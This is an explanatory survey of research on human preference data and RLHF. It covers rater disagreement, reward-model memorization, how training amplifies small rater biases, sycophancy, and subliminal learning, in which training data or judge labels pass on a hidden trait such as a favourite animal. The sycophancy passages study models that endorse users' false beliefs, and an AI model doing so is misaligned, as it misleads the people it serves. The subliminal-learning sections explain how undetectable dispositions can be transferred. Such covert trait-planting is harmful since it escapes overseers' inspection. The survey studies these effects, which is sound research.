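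The last column of the table compares two ways of testing. In a random split, the test examples come from people who also wrote training examples. Geva and colleagues instead held out everything that a group of five people had written. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split for all five groups they tried. On the other datasets, it fell for only about half the groups. Each group had at most about 130 OpenBookQA questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

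Accuracy could drop because some people write harder questions. To check, the researchers held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set in place of an equal number of others. Accuracy on the rest of the writer's examples rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed on MNLI. Harder questions wouldn't explain the gains on the first two datasets, so the model must have been missing something specific to the writer.

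Knowing who the rater is can also help a model predict their judgments of texts they didn't write. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight datasets in which several people had labeled the same texts, for example for emotion or humor. Giving the model a learned set of numbers for each rater improved its predictions on six of the eight. On an emotion dataset with 82 raters, this raised one model's accuracy from 63% to 70%. Adding the rater's code to the text instead, as Geva and colleagues had done, lowered it to 61%.

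### Do beliefs matter more than identity?

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such differences. They asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts, then asked about the participants' beliefs and backgrounds. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words.

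People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did conservatives (−0.37). Women found these posts more offensive than men did, and Black participants found them more offensive than White participants did. Each gap would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.15 if the groups were the same size. Sap and colleagues expected White participants to take more offense at posts in African American English, but found no reliable difference by race. Only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

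Raters' beliefs about race unsurprisingly predict their ratings, because the scale and the ratings partly measure the same view. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to object to a post that also denies it. Sap and colleagues also report each association separately, so their figures don't show how much politics matters among people who share the same beliefs about race.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and those with more racist beliefs again gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. The correlation between its scores and the racism ratings was 0.29 for raters high in racist beliefs and 0.17 for raters low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call this part a pilot.

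If beliefs matter more than identity, a developer who recruits a demographically varied group of raters may still not get a range of opinions. Asking a model to rate as the missing people would doesn't solve this. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that giving an AI judge a demographic profile shifted all of its ratings in one direction, and the shift did not reliably match the group's views. The profile helped only when the shift happened to bring the judge's ratings closer to people's.

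### How much do groups differ?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of AI answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers from a common pool on five qualities. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did.

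These percentages come from a type of regression that normally describes odds, not average scores. If they describe odds here, the gaps are smaller than they sound. For example, if a White rater had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the scale, a comparable Black rater would have a 59% chance. People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

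*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is a study of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain who compared 28 models. Age mattered most, and a model's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another. The raters held their own conversations with the models, so some of the difference may come from what younger and older people asked about.

Other evidence suggests that demographic groups make similar judgments. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected over 23,000 judgments from 550 raters on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. In each dilemma, one option showed more of a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Groups defined by nationality, age and gender chose that option at nearly the same rates. Excluding a category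 with only a few dozen ratings, the largest gap was 6 points, between people aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, and people aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41% of the time.

This large study counts against the idea that demographics shape every judgment. But averages can hide disagreement. If younger people chose the empathetic option in one half of the dilemmas and older people chose it in the other half, their averages would match even though they disagreed every time. The breakdown leaves out politics and ethnicity, which mattered in Ali and colleagues' study, and most of the raters were American or British. Demographics also predicted almost none of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured, but two groups can be equally consistent and still want different answers.

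### Training on one group's ratings

To see whether group differences survive training, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven language models on one group's ratings at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on it than those trained on Black raters'.

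All three differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the effect of training. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points. Replacing those ratings with a majority vote cut the improvement to 16 points, so how the developers combined ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Some of that loss may have come from less data, because a vote turns several ratings into one label.

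The results for emotional awareness are also odd. Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Perhaps these raters accepted answers that others would have marked down, so training changed the models less. Or GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal and White raters. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but that doesn't rule this out, because the experts could judge emotional awareness the same way. A better test would be to have each group rate the models trained on the other group's ratings.

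The number of raters from a group may not determine how closely a model matches them. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with people who had rated offensive language. Young men from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group, with 169 people, but in most comparisons the models resembled them least. Lai and colleagues conclude that adding more raters from a group isn't enough. Their experiment can't show this, because they didn't train the models on these ratings, so the group's size couldn't have affected the models. The differences were also modest. About 22% of these men were among the quarter of raters most similar to the model, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

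### What do reward models memorize?

Developers usually pool everyone's labels instead of training a model for each group. Researchers can only tell whether a reward model trained on pooled labels still reflects individual raters if the data records who made each choice. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include this information.

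PRISM and Community Alignment are two exceptions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries and links each rating to the rater's anonymous code and detailed profile. Kirk and colleagues report that its British and American samples include 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Community Alignment covers about 3,200 people in five countries.

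Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a small language model as a reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset. Each pair of answers appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. For each pair, they calculated

memorization = P(correct | trained on the pair) − P(correct | not trained on the pair),

where P(correct) is the average probability that the reward models gave to the rater's actual choice. If that probability is 90% after training on the pair and 60% without it, the memorization score is 0.3. A score near zero can mean that the reward models were right both times or wrong both times, so the researchers also examined the two parts separately.

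They kept or removed all of a person's pairs together. This matters because a PRISM participant who scores four answers to one prompt creates six pairs, and a random split could put some of these in the training set and others in the test set. If the reward model has learned that A beat B and B beat C, it can predict that A beats C without learning anything general about good answers.

Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for features that predicted memorization. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never received this information, but each language model has a recognizable style, and the reward models learned to favor the styles of models that people usually liked. When a less popular model won, they tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it, so in effect they memorized the exceptions. The participants' own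 traits predicted memorization only modestly.

In Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the answers, so this shortcut was unavailable. Participants' traits were the second strongest predictor, after how clearly people preferred one answer to the other. Most of the effect came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on this group's choices when they had not trained on data from the group. The group's English and topics did not noticeably differ from other people's, but nearly all its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated participants.

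Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorized this trait through people's prompts and choices. But their results fit at least as well with the models memorizing second-wave participants' choices one by one. The models would have to do this if those participants chose less carefully or disagreed more with one another. When the researchers held out one person from the second wave, about four fifths of the others were still in the training set. If the wave had shared a pattern, the models could have learned it from those people and applied it to the missing one, but they predicted that person's choices poorly. Or the wave, at 13% of participants, may have been too small for the models to learn its pattern.

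The estimates for unseen pairs are noisy because each pair was missing from only five subsets. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy peaked after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorization. A smaller repeat of the experiment with a model three times as large gave similar results. The researchers trained only reward models, so the results don't show how much a policy would change.

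### How a prompt can give the rater away

A reward model receives the prompt, which the rater often wrote, but not the rater's name or age. Later in a conversation, it also receives the earlier turns, which can include answers the rater chose.

A prompt can affect the predicted choice only by changing how the two answers compare. Suppose the score of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = q(y) + t(x) + s(x) · g(y),

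where q(y) is the answer's quality, t(x) depends only on the prompt, s(x) reflects signs of who wrote the prompt, and g(y) is 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one. If A is short and B is long, the difference between their scores is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = q(A) − q(B) + s(x).

The term t(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt, but s(x) remains.

Now suppose the two answers are equally good. Half the raters type in lower case and choose the short answer 73% of the time. The other half write in full sentences and choose the long answer 73% of the time. Overall, each answer wins half the time, so a reward model that did not use the prompt would score them equally. One that uses the prompt can fit the labels better by setting s(x) to 1 for lower-case prompts and −1 for the others. A policy trained on its scores would tend to give short answers to anyone who types in lower case,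 including people who want long ones.

For this to happen, people's writing has to reveal something about them, and there is good evidence that it can. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who labeled the same sentence pairs and explained each label. From one label and its explanation, a classifier identified the person 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the average of 50 labels and explanations from one person, its accuracy rose to 96.4%. Averaging helps because it evens out differences in subject between explanations, leaving the person's consistent habits.

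To check whether subject matter explained the differences in style between people, Chen and colleagues shuffled the names on the four explanations of each sentence pair 5,000 times. The real differences were much larger than those found after shuffling. Still, telling four people apart is far easier than telling a thousand apart, and explanations may reveal more about who wrote them than chat prompts do.

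The number of prompts per person may also matter. In the data Verhoeven and colleagues studied, each person wrote about 19 prompts in PRISM and about 60 in Community Alignment. A reward model therefore had more chances to learn each person's habits in Community Alignment, which could be one reason participants' traits mattered more there. If everyone instead judges answers to the same assigned prompts, as in Ali and colleagues' study, a reward model can't learn anything about the rater from the prompts.

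### Identity, opinion, recruitment and task assignment

When a group makes unusual choices, the trait that defines the group may have little to do with them. The less educated participants in Community Alignment are an example.

| Possible cause | Why their choices might differ | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People with less schooling may find different answers useful | Compare education levels within one recruitment wave |
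| Opinion | They may hold different views on the topics discussed | Measure everyone's views and compare people who share them |
| Recruitment | The second wave may have attracted people with less time or practice | Recruit similar people in both waves |
| Task assignment | They may have judged different prompts or answers | Give everyone the same prompts and answers |

The existing data can't separate the effect of education from that of recruitment. The second wave included no university graduates, and people in the first wave with at most a secondary education made up about 2% of all participants. Community Alignment gave the same starting prompt to different people in about 2% of conversations, so it is of little use for separating out the effect of task assignment either.

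The right response depends on the cause. If people in the second wave rushed, the developer should improve recruitment or pay. If they need different answers, discarding their labels would make the model worse for people like them. If they hold different opinions, the developer has to decide whose opinions the model should reflect, however good the data is.

### Splitting data by rater

Geva and colleagues recommend that test data come from people who did not contribute to the training data. A developer can apply this to preference labels by training two reward models, one on a random split and one on a split where no rater appears in both the training and test sets. If the first model predicts choices better, it probably benefited from having seen the same raters in training. The two training sets should be the same size, since more data alone can improve accuracy.

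As with the writers, some raters may be harder to predict. The developer can check for this by moving a few of a held-out rater's labels into the training set. If the reward model then predicts that rater's other choices better, it was missing information specific to the rater. The moved labels should come from different conversations than the choices being predicted. Otherwise, the reward model may improve only because it has trained on the same prompts.

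A split by rater, like Ouyang and colleagues' test with new contractors, can't reveal habits that all the raters share. Developers can also hold out things other than raters. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing reward models on answers from language models that were absent from training, which would show how much the reward models rely on familiar styles. Holding out the whole second wave of Community Alignment would help explain the result for less educated participants. If reward models trained without anyone from that wave predicted those participants' choices no worse, the people in the wave probably shared no pattern that the models could learn.

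## Why does training enlarge a small bias?

A policy can exaggerate raters' preferences even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose people choose a bulleted answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. A reward model that gives bullets a small bonus reflects that preference correctly, but a policy trained on its scores may use bullets almost every time, because training maximizes the score rather than reproducing how often people chose each answer.

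### From a 55% preference to a 96% habit

Policy training maximizes average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model. Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, and move a tiny amount of probability from B to A. Per unit moved, the reward rises by r_A − r_B and the penalty rises by

β · [log(π_A / start_A) − log(π_B / start_B)],

where start_A and π_A are the probabilities of A before and after training. At the best policy these two amounts are equal, since otherwise moving a little more probability one way or the other would improve the total. Setting them equal gives

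π_A / π_B = (start_A / start_B) · e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

The same argument works for any number of answers:

π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. DPO has the same ideal policy.

A 55% win rate for answers with bullets corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose the starting model uses bullets in 30% of its answers to a prompt, or odds of 0.43. At β = 0.1, the gap divided by β is 2.0, so training multiplies the odds by e^2.0, or 7.4. The new odds are 3.2, so bullets appear in 76% of answers.

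| β | Training multiplies the odds by | Share of answers with bullets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 520 million | almost 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. It also shows that, when there are two possible answers, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. The model would match the raters' 80/20 split only at β = 1.

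The drift penalty is too small to prevent this. Going from 30% to 76% bullets raises the average reward by about 0.09 points, while the penalty at β = 0.1 is only about 0.045 points.

Training enlarges a small bias toward good answers in the same way. If raters pick the more accurate answer only 55% of the time, because they often miss the error in the other one, the same arithmetic gives a policy that favors the accurate answer far more often than the raters did. Slocum and colleagues similarly argue that when raters disagree only by accident, sharpening their choices works like a majority vote. Sharpening does harm when the minority had good reason for its preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one technique for a geometry problem and 40% prefer another. At β = 0.1, the policy would try the more popular technique 98% of the time, even on problems that only the other one can solve.

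### What the example leaves out

Real answers differ in quality as well as in whether they use bullets. The share with bullets still comes out at 76% if the starting model uses bullets equally often in its good and bad answers and the reward adds the bonus for bullets to the score for quality. The share rises more if the better answers already tend to have bullets, and less, or not at all, if they tend to be in prose.

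The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by some number has exactly the same effect as dividing β by that number. The example uses unscaled scores from the Bradley–Terry fit. If a developer doubled those scores before training, β = 0.1 would have the effect of β = 0.05, and the 76% would rise to 96%.

Real training may not reach the ideal policy that the formula describes. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out the highest reward that any policy could earn for a given amount of drift. They then trained small models to summarize Reddit posts and to respond safely to harmful requests. DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, all fell well short of the limit. Only best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers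 and a program keeps the one with the highest score, came close. At the largest drift, it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

A real policy may therefore gain fewer bullets than the table suggests. But adding bullets is easier than reasoning better, so a policy that is far from ideal in total reward could still be close to ideal on formatting.

### Why more labels may not help

Training amplifies chance errors just as it amplifies real preferences. If raters had no preference about bullets, a sample of 100 labels could still easily show a 55% win rate for bullets by luck, and the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would again use them 76% of the time. With 10,000 labels, a typical error would move bullet use only from 30% to 34%.

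But more labels don't remove a bias that raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the two problems in a formula that compares how often models and people repeat themselves. One part of the difference comes from limited data and imperfect training, and can shrink as the data grow. The other comes from the training objective and can remain even with unlimited data. In the bullet example, two raters choosing independently would pick the same format 50.5% of the time, while two answers from the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would match 64% of the time. The formula doesn't show which part is larger in a real model.

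Between pure chance and a universal lean lies the case where a particular group of raters leans together, perhaps because they had the same training session or work for the same contractor. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated labels into the number of independent labels that would be equally informative:

n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between any two labels in the group, from 0 for independent labels to 1 for identical ones. If ρ were 0.05, 1,000 labels would count as about 20 independent ones. A million labels would also count as about 20, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ.

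With 20 effective labels, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so one group of raters could favor bullets 55% of the time and the next only 45% by chance alone. Correlation makes the lean of the one group actually hired depend more on chance, and policy training then enlarges that lean. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, the average lean across all the groups a developer might have hired stays the same. The cheapest protection is to spread the work across more groups. The same 1,000 labels from ten unrelated groups of 100 would count as about 168.

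### When the reason for a choice goes unrecorded

Raters share some biases, but the right answer often depends on something about the rater that the data don't include. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's income, the day of the week, a momentary mistake, and the instructions given that day.

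Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a few need that information badly. Each comparison counts equally, however much is at stake for the person making it, so the labels favor leaving the grant out. If 80% of users vote that way, the chatbot almost never mentions the grant at β = 0.1.

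With two answers, this is majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can fit any set of scores. The ranking can differ from both the average benefit and the majority's choice. Suppose there are three answers and two groups of raters, and everyone always picks the answer that benefits them more.

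| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit to 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average benefit | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Answer A has by far the highest average benefit, and it beats each of the others 60% of the time. Yet B gets the higher Borda count, because it beats A 40% of the time and C every time. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.3 points ahead of A, so training at β = 0.1 multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 21. If the developer had left out C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, A would have scored higher than B. So the choice of which answers to show raters can change which one wins.

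Hidden context is sometimes harmless. The ranking matches average benefit if the unrecorded influences vary independently from answer to answer and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each, as ordinary carelessness might. It goes wrong when an unrecorded fact matters much more for some answers than for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that uses only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, will in some cases rank answers differently from their average benefit. Ignoring how strongly people feel also has an advantage, since a system that followed intensity would give the most extreme users the most influence.

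Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average benefit can be lost this way. In their model, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own values, in which a number k sets how closely choices follow values. At k = 5, someone picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. At that k, if each person makes one comparison, then for any training method there is some population for which the best achievable average benefit is about 2.5 times what the method delivers. The standard method can do much worse. When the policy has to stay near its starting model, the method's worst-case ratio grows exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit if the selection of one answer for a pair depends on the other. These are worst cases built for a proof, so little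 can be inferred from them about a typical population.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found an effect of hidden context in real data. In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on the pooled labels doesn't receive the criterion used for each pair. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, each with one safe and one harmful response. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Using only the harmlessness labels doesn't solve the problem, because that reward model did no better than chance at identifying the more helpful of two answers to an ordinary request.

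### When does training make a model more agreeable?

Sycophancy is harder to analyze than a bias toward bullets because the rewarded behavior depends on who is asking. An answer that agrees with one user contradicts a user who believes the opposite. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training increases it. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and sort the answers by whether they endorse that belief.

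For a given prompt, let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the rest. The share of agreeing answers then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

The bullet example is a special case. With p = 0.3, m₁ = 7.4 and m₀ = 1, the change is 0.46, which raises the rate from 30% to 76%. Shapira and colleagues' general result is that a behavior becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(r/β) across the starting model's own answers. The theorem assumes that the reward is fixed and that training reaches the ideal policy for every prompt.

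Under light training, where β is large, only the average scores matter, and agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. Under heavy training, a few exceptional answers can make agreement fall instead. Suppose that half of the starting answers agree and score 1. Of the other half, 1% are brilliant corrections that score 3, and the rest score 0. At β = 1, agreement rises from 50% to about 70%. At β = 0.1, it falls almost to zero, because each brilliant correction is weighted by e^30, while each agreeing answer is weighted by only e^10. A developer who tests a lightly trained version could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the final one.

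To connect the scores to raters, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited labels and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers then equals the average log odds that the agreeing answer wins. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still score slightly lower on average. This happens, for example, if 90% of them win 60% of their comparisons and the other 10% win only 1%, which gives an overall win rate of 54%. When people's choices don't fit the formula, the result is guaranteed only if raters' lean toward agreeing answers exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the misfit.

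Shapira and colleagues, like Lambert, worry that raters who judge answers to their own prompts may favor answers that repeat the raters' mistakes, but they didn't test this.

Researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's doubtful guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and had a language model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

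For most prompts, these reward models scored the correction higher than agreement. As N grew in best-of-N selection, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where the correction had. This matches the theory's prediction, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

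The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The agreeing answers came from instructing the model to support the user, which probably also made its tone warmer, so some of the gap may reflect tone. One of the prompts is also just a question about the model's favorite color, so there is nothing to correct.

### How far habits have grown in practice

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurements, comparing what policies wrote after training with the preference data behind their reward models. In a dataset of conversations with an assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the policy's answers were. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more from the original post. The trained policy's summaries were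 twice as long, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post also doubled.

The labels could contain a bias toward lists large enough to explain the result, even though raters appeared not to favor them. Raising the share of answers with lists from 8% to 50% at β = 0.1 takes a reward gap of about 0.24, which corresponds to lists winning 56% of the time against answers without them. When lists are this rare, few pairs contain exactly one answer with a list, so this bias would put lists in about 8.9% of winners and 7.1% of losers. Eisenstein and colleagues report both figures only as roughly 8%, which doesn't rule out such a bias.

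Eisenstein and colleagues also point to the reward model's errors on answers unlike those that raters compared. If a reward model learns from summaries of similar length that slightly longer ones are better, it may keep raising scores for longer summaries, even at lengths every rater would have objected to. This adds to the growth described by the exponential formula, which takes the scores as given.

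They also tested whether averaging several reward models would help. They built five, each on a language model pretrained separately from scratch, and two of these ranked different answers first among 16 candidates more than half the time. Averaging canceled some of their individual errors. When the average was used for best-of-N selection on the summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting model's in 90% of cases, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model. But policies trained on the average still drifted toward lists and long summaries, because all five reward models scored these higher. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that as a developer averages more reward models, the policy approaches the one that their common average would produce, including any bias they share.

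### When a bias does not grow

A low β isn't enough to make a habit spread. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model at β = 0.02 without a length penalty, and after 600 steps it expressed no more confidence than before. Even a 51% preference for confident wording would have multiplied the odds of such wording by more than 7 in the ideal policy. Either the reward model did not consistently score confident wording higher, or training stopped far short of the ideal policy.

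Training also barely changes a habit when the starting model almost always or almost never shows it on a given prompt, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The 30% in the bullet example was the share of responses to a single prompt. If the starting model instead always used bullets for 30% of prompts and never for the rest, training would leave the total at 30%, whatever the raters preferred. For the same reason, Shapira and colleagues expect little added sycophancy on questions where the starting model gives the same answer regardless of what the user believes.

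*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a drawback of that stability. An answer that the starting model never gives will never appear after training, even if every rater would prefer it. In less extreme cases, the result depends on β. Suppose the starting model gives one of two answers 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer the other. At β = 1, the trained model still gives the first answer 98% of the time, so the raters have hardly any influence. At β = 0.1, it gives that answer only 2% of the time, so the 30% of raters who preferred it have almost no influence.

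## Can a preference label carry a trait unrelated to the text being judged?

Some training data can pass on a trait that no reader would find in it, unlike a preference for bullet points, which someone can notice by reading enough winning answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they named subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. One copy of a language model, the teacher, is told to love owls and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a second copy, the student, on the rest, without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl.

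The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. It named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when training could adjust only a very small add-on to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is a fragile product of such add-ons. They also found that it often vanished when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with and in 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues later showed that add-ons aren't essential, since training all the parameters also passes on the trait if there is far more data.

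The teacher in these experiments writes every number the student trains on, so it has many more ways to pass on a hidden pattern than a judge who only picks the better response.

### A judge that only picks winners

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, reversed the roles. The student, a copy of the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B with no special instruction, continued each list of numbers in five ways. A second copy acted as the judge. For a prompt p and a continuation c, the judge's score was

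score(c) = log P(c | p, "you love cats") − log P(c | p, neutral instruction),

where P is the probability that the judge model would have written c itself. If the instruction about cats makes a list 1.5 times as probable, the list scores log 1.5, or 0.41. The highest-scoring of the five lists became the winner and the lowest-scoring became the loser. Magistrali and colleagues then trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO.

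Training on lists of numbers might change a model's favorite animal regardless of the labels. To check, the researchers trained another copy of the student on the same pairs with every label swapped. They also trained a control model on pairs picked by a judge with no favorite animal. They then asked each model to choose among five animals, with the question worded 50 ways. The table gives the change in preference for the judge's animal. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is presumably percentage points.

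| Judge's animal | Original labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Gap between original and swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

For cats and lions, the swap is good evidence that the labels carried the preference, because the two students trained on identical text. For pandas, the effect was close to zero. The experiment also seems to use only one trained model per condition, so it is hard to tell how much the figures would vary across training runs. The 50 wordings don't measure that variation, since they were all put to the same model.

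When the student imitated the winning lists, the effects started small and grew over repeated rounds of training, as the paper's abstract describes. With DPO, contrary to the abstract, the gap shrank in the second round for all three animals, for example from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions.

Magistrali and colleagues also built the pairs to carry as much of the trait as possible. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of five lists are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two lists picked at random. Besides picking the winner, the judge determined which two of the five lists entered the data. The score also subtracts the neutral judge's assessment, which removes nearly everything that would normally affect a judge's choice.

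A more ordinary judge reads two answers and says which is better. In a preliminary test, Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences". When the judge had only been instructed to love an animal, the results were the opposite of what was expected. The student trained on the original labels should have preferred the judge's animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did on over 50% of the questions, but it did so on 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Judges that had acquired the preference through training gave better results for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

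### Using the judge's whole score

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) dropped both the selection of extreme pairs and the subtraction. Its judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal by either an instruction or earlier training. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and the judge scored each one according to the probability it gave that list. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO then made lists scoring above the average for their prompt more probable and the others less probable.

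Almost none of that score depends on the animal. Kim and Choi estimate that 96% to 99.6% of a judge's effect is common to all the judges in their design. To isolate the rest, they trained students in pairs from the same starting point, using judges with different preferences. For example, one student's judge preferred elephants and the other's preferred tigers. Anything both judges rewarded should shift both students similarly, so they measured only how much the students diverged.

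They did this in 48 settings, which combined two small models, two ways of giving the judge its animal, two kinds of text (invented words and decimal numbers) and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings in which the student broke the format rules too often. In 17 of the other 46, the students moved apart in the direction of their judges' animals, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which means about one of the 17 is probably a false alarm. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

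The shifts were small. Kim and Choi measured the ratio of the probabilities that each student assigned to the two animals' names. In the median successful setting, this ratio was about 6% higher for one student than for its partner. If one student were equally likely to name either animal, a difference of that size would mean its partner named one of them about 51.5% of the time. The researchers also sampled actual answers in twelve settings. In two, the students' choices moved toward the judge's animal by less than a percentage point, but neither result is convincing given the number of tests.

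Kim and Choi found better evidence that the judge's animal caused the shift in probabilities. In two settings, they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed. The students still changed as much overall, but they no longer shifted toward the judges' animals.

### Why it works in some settings and not in others

Kim and Choi break the process into four stages, any of which can fail:

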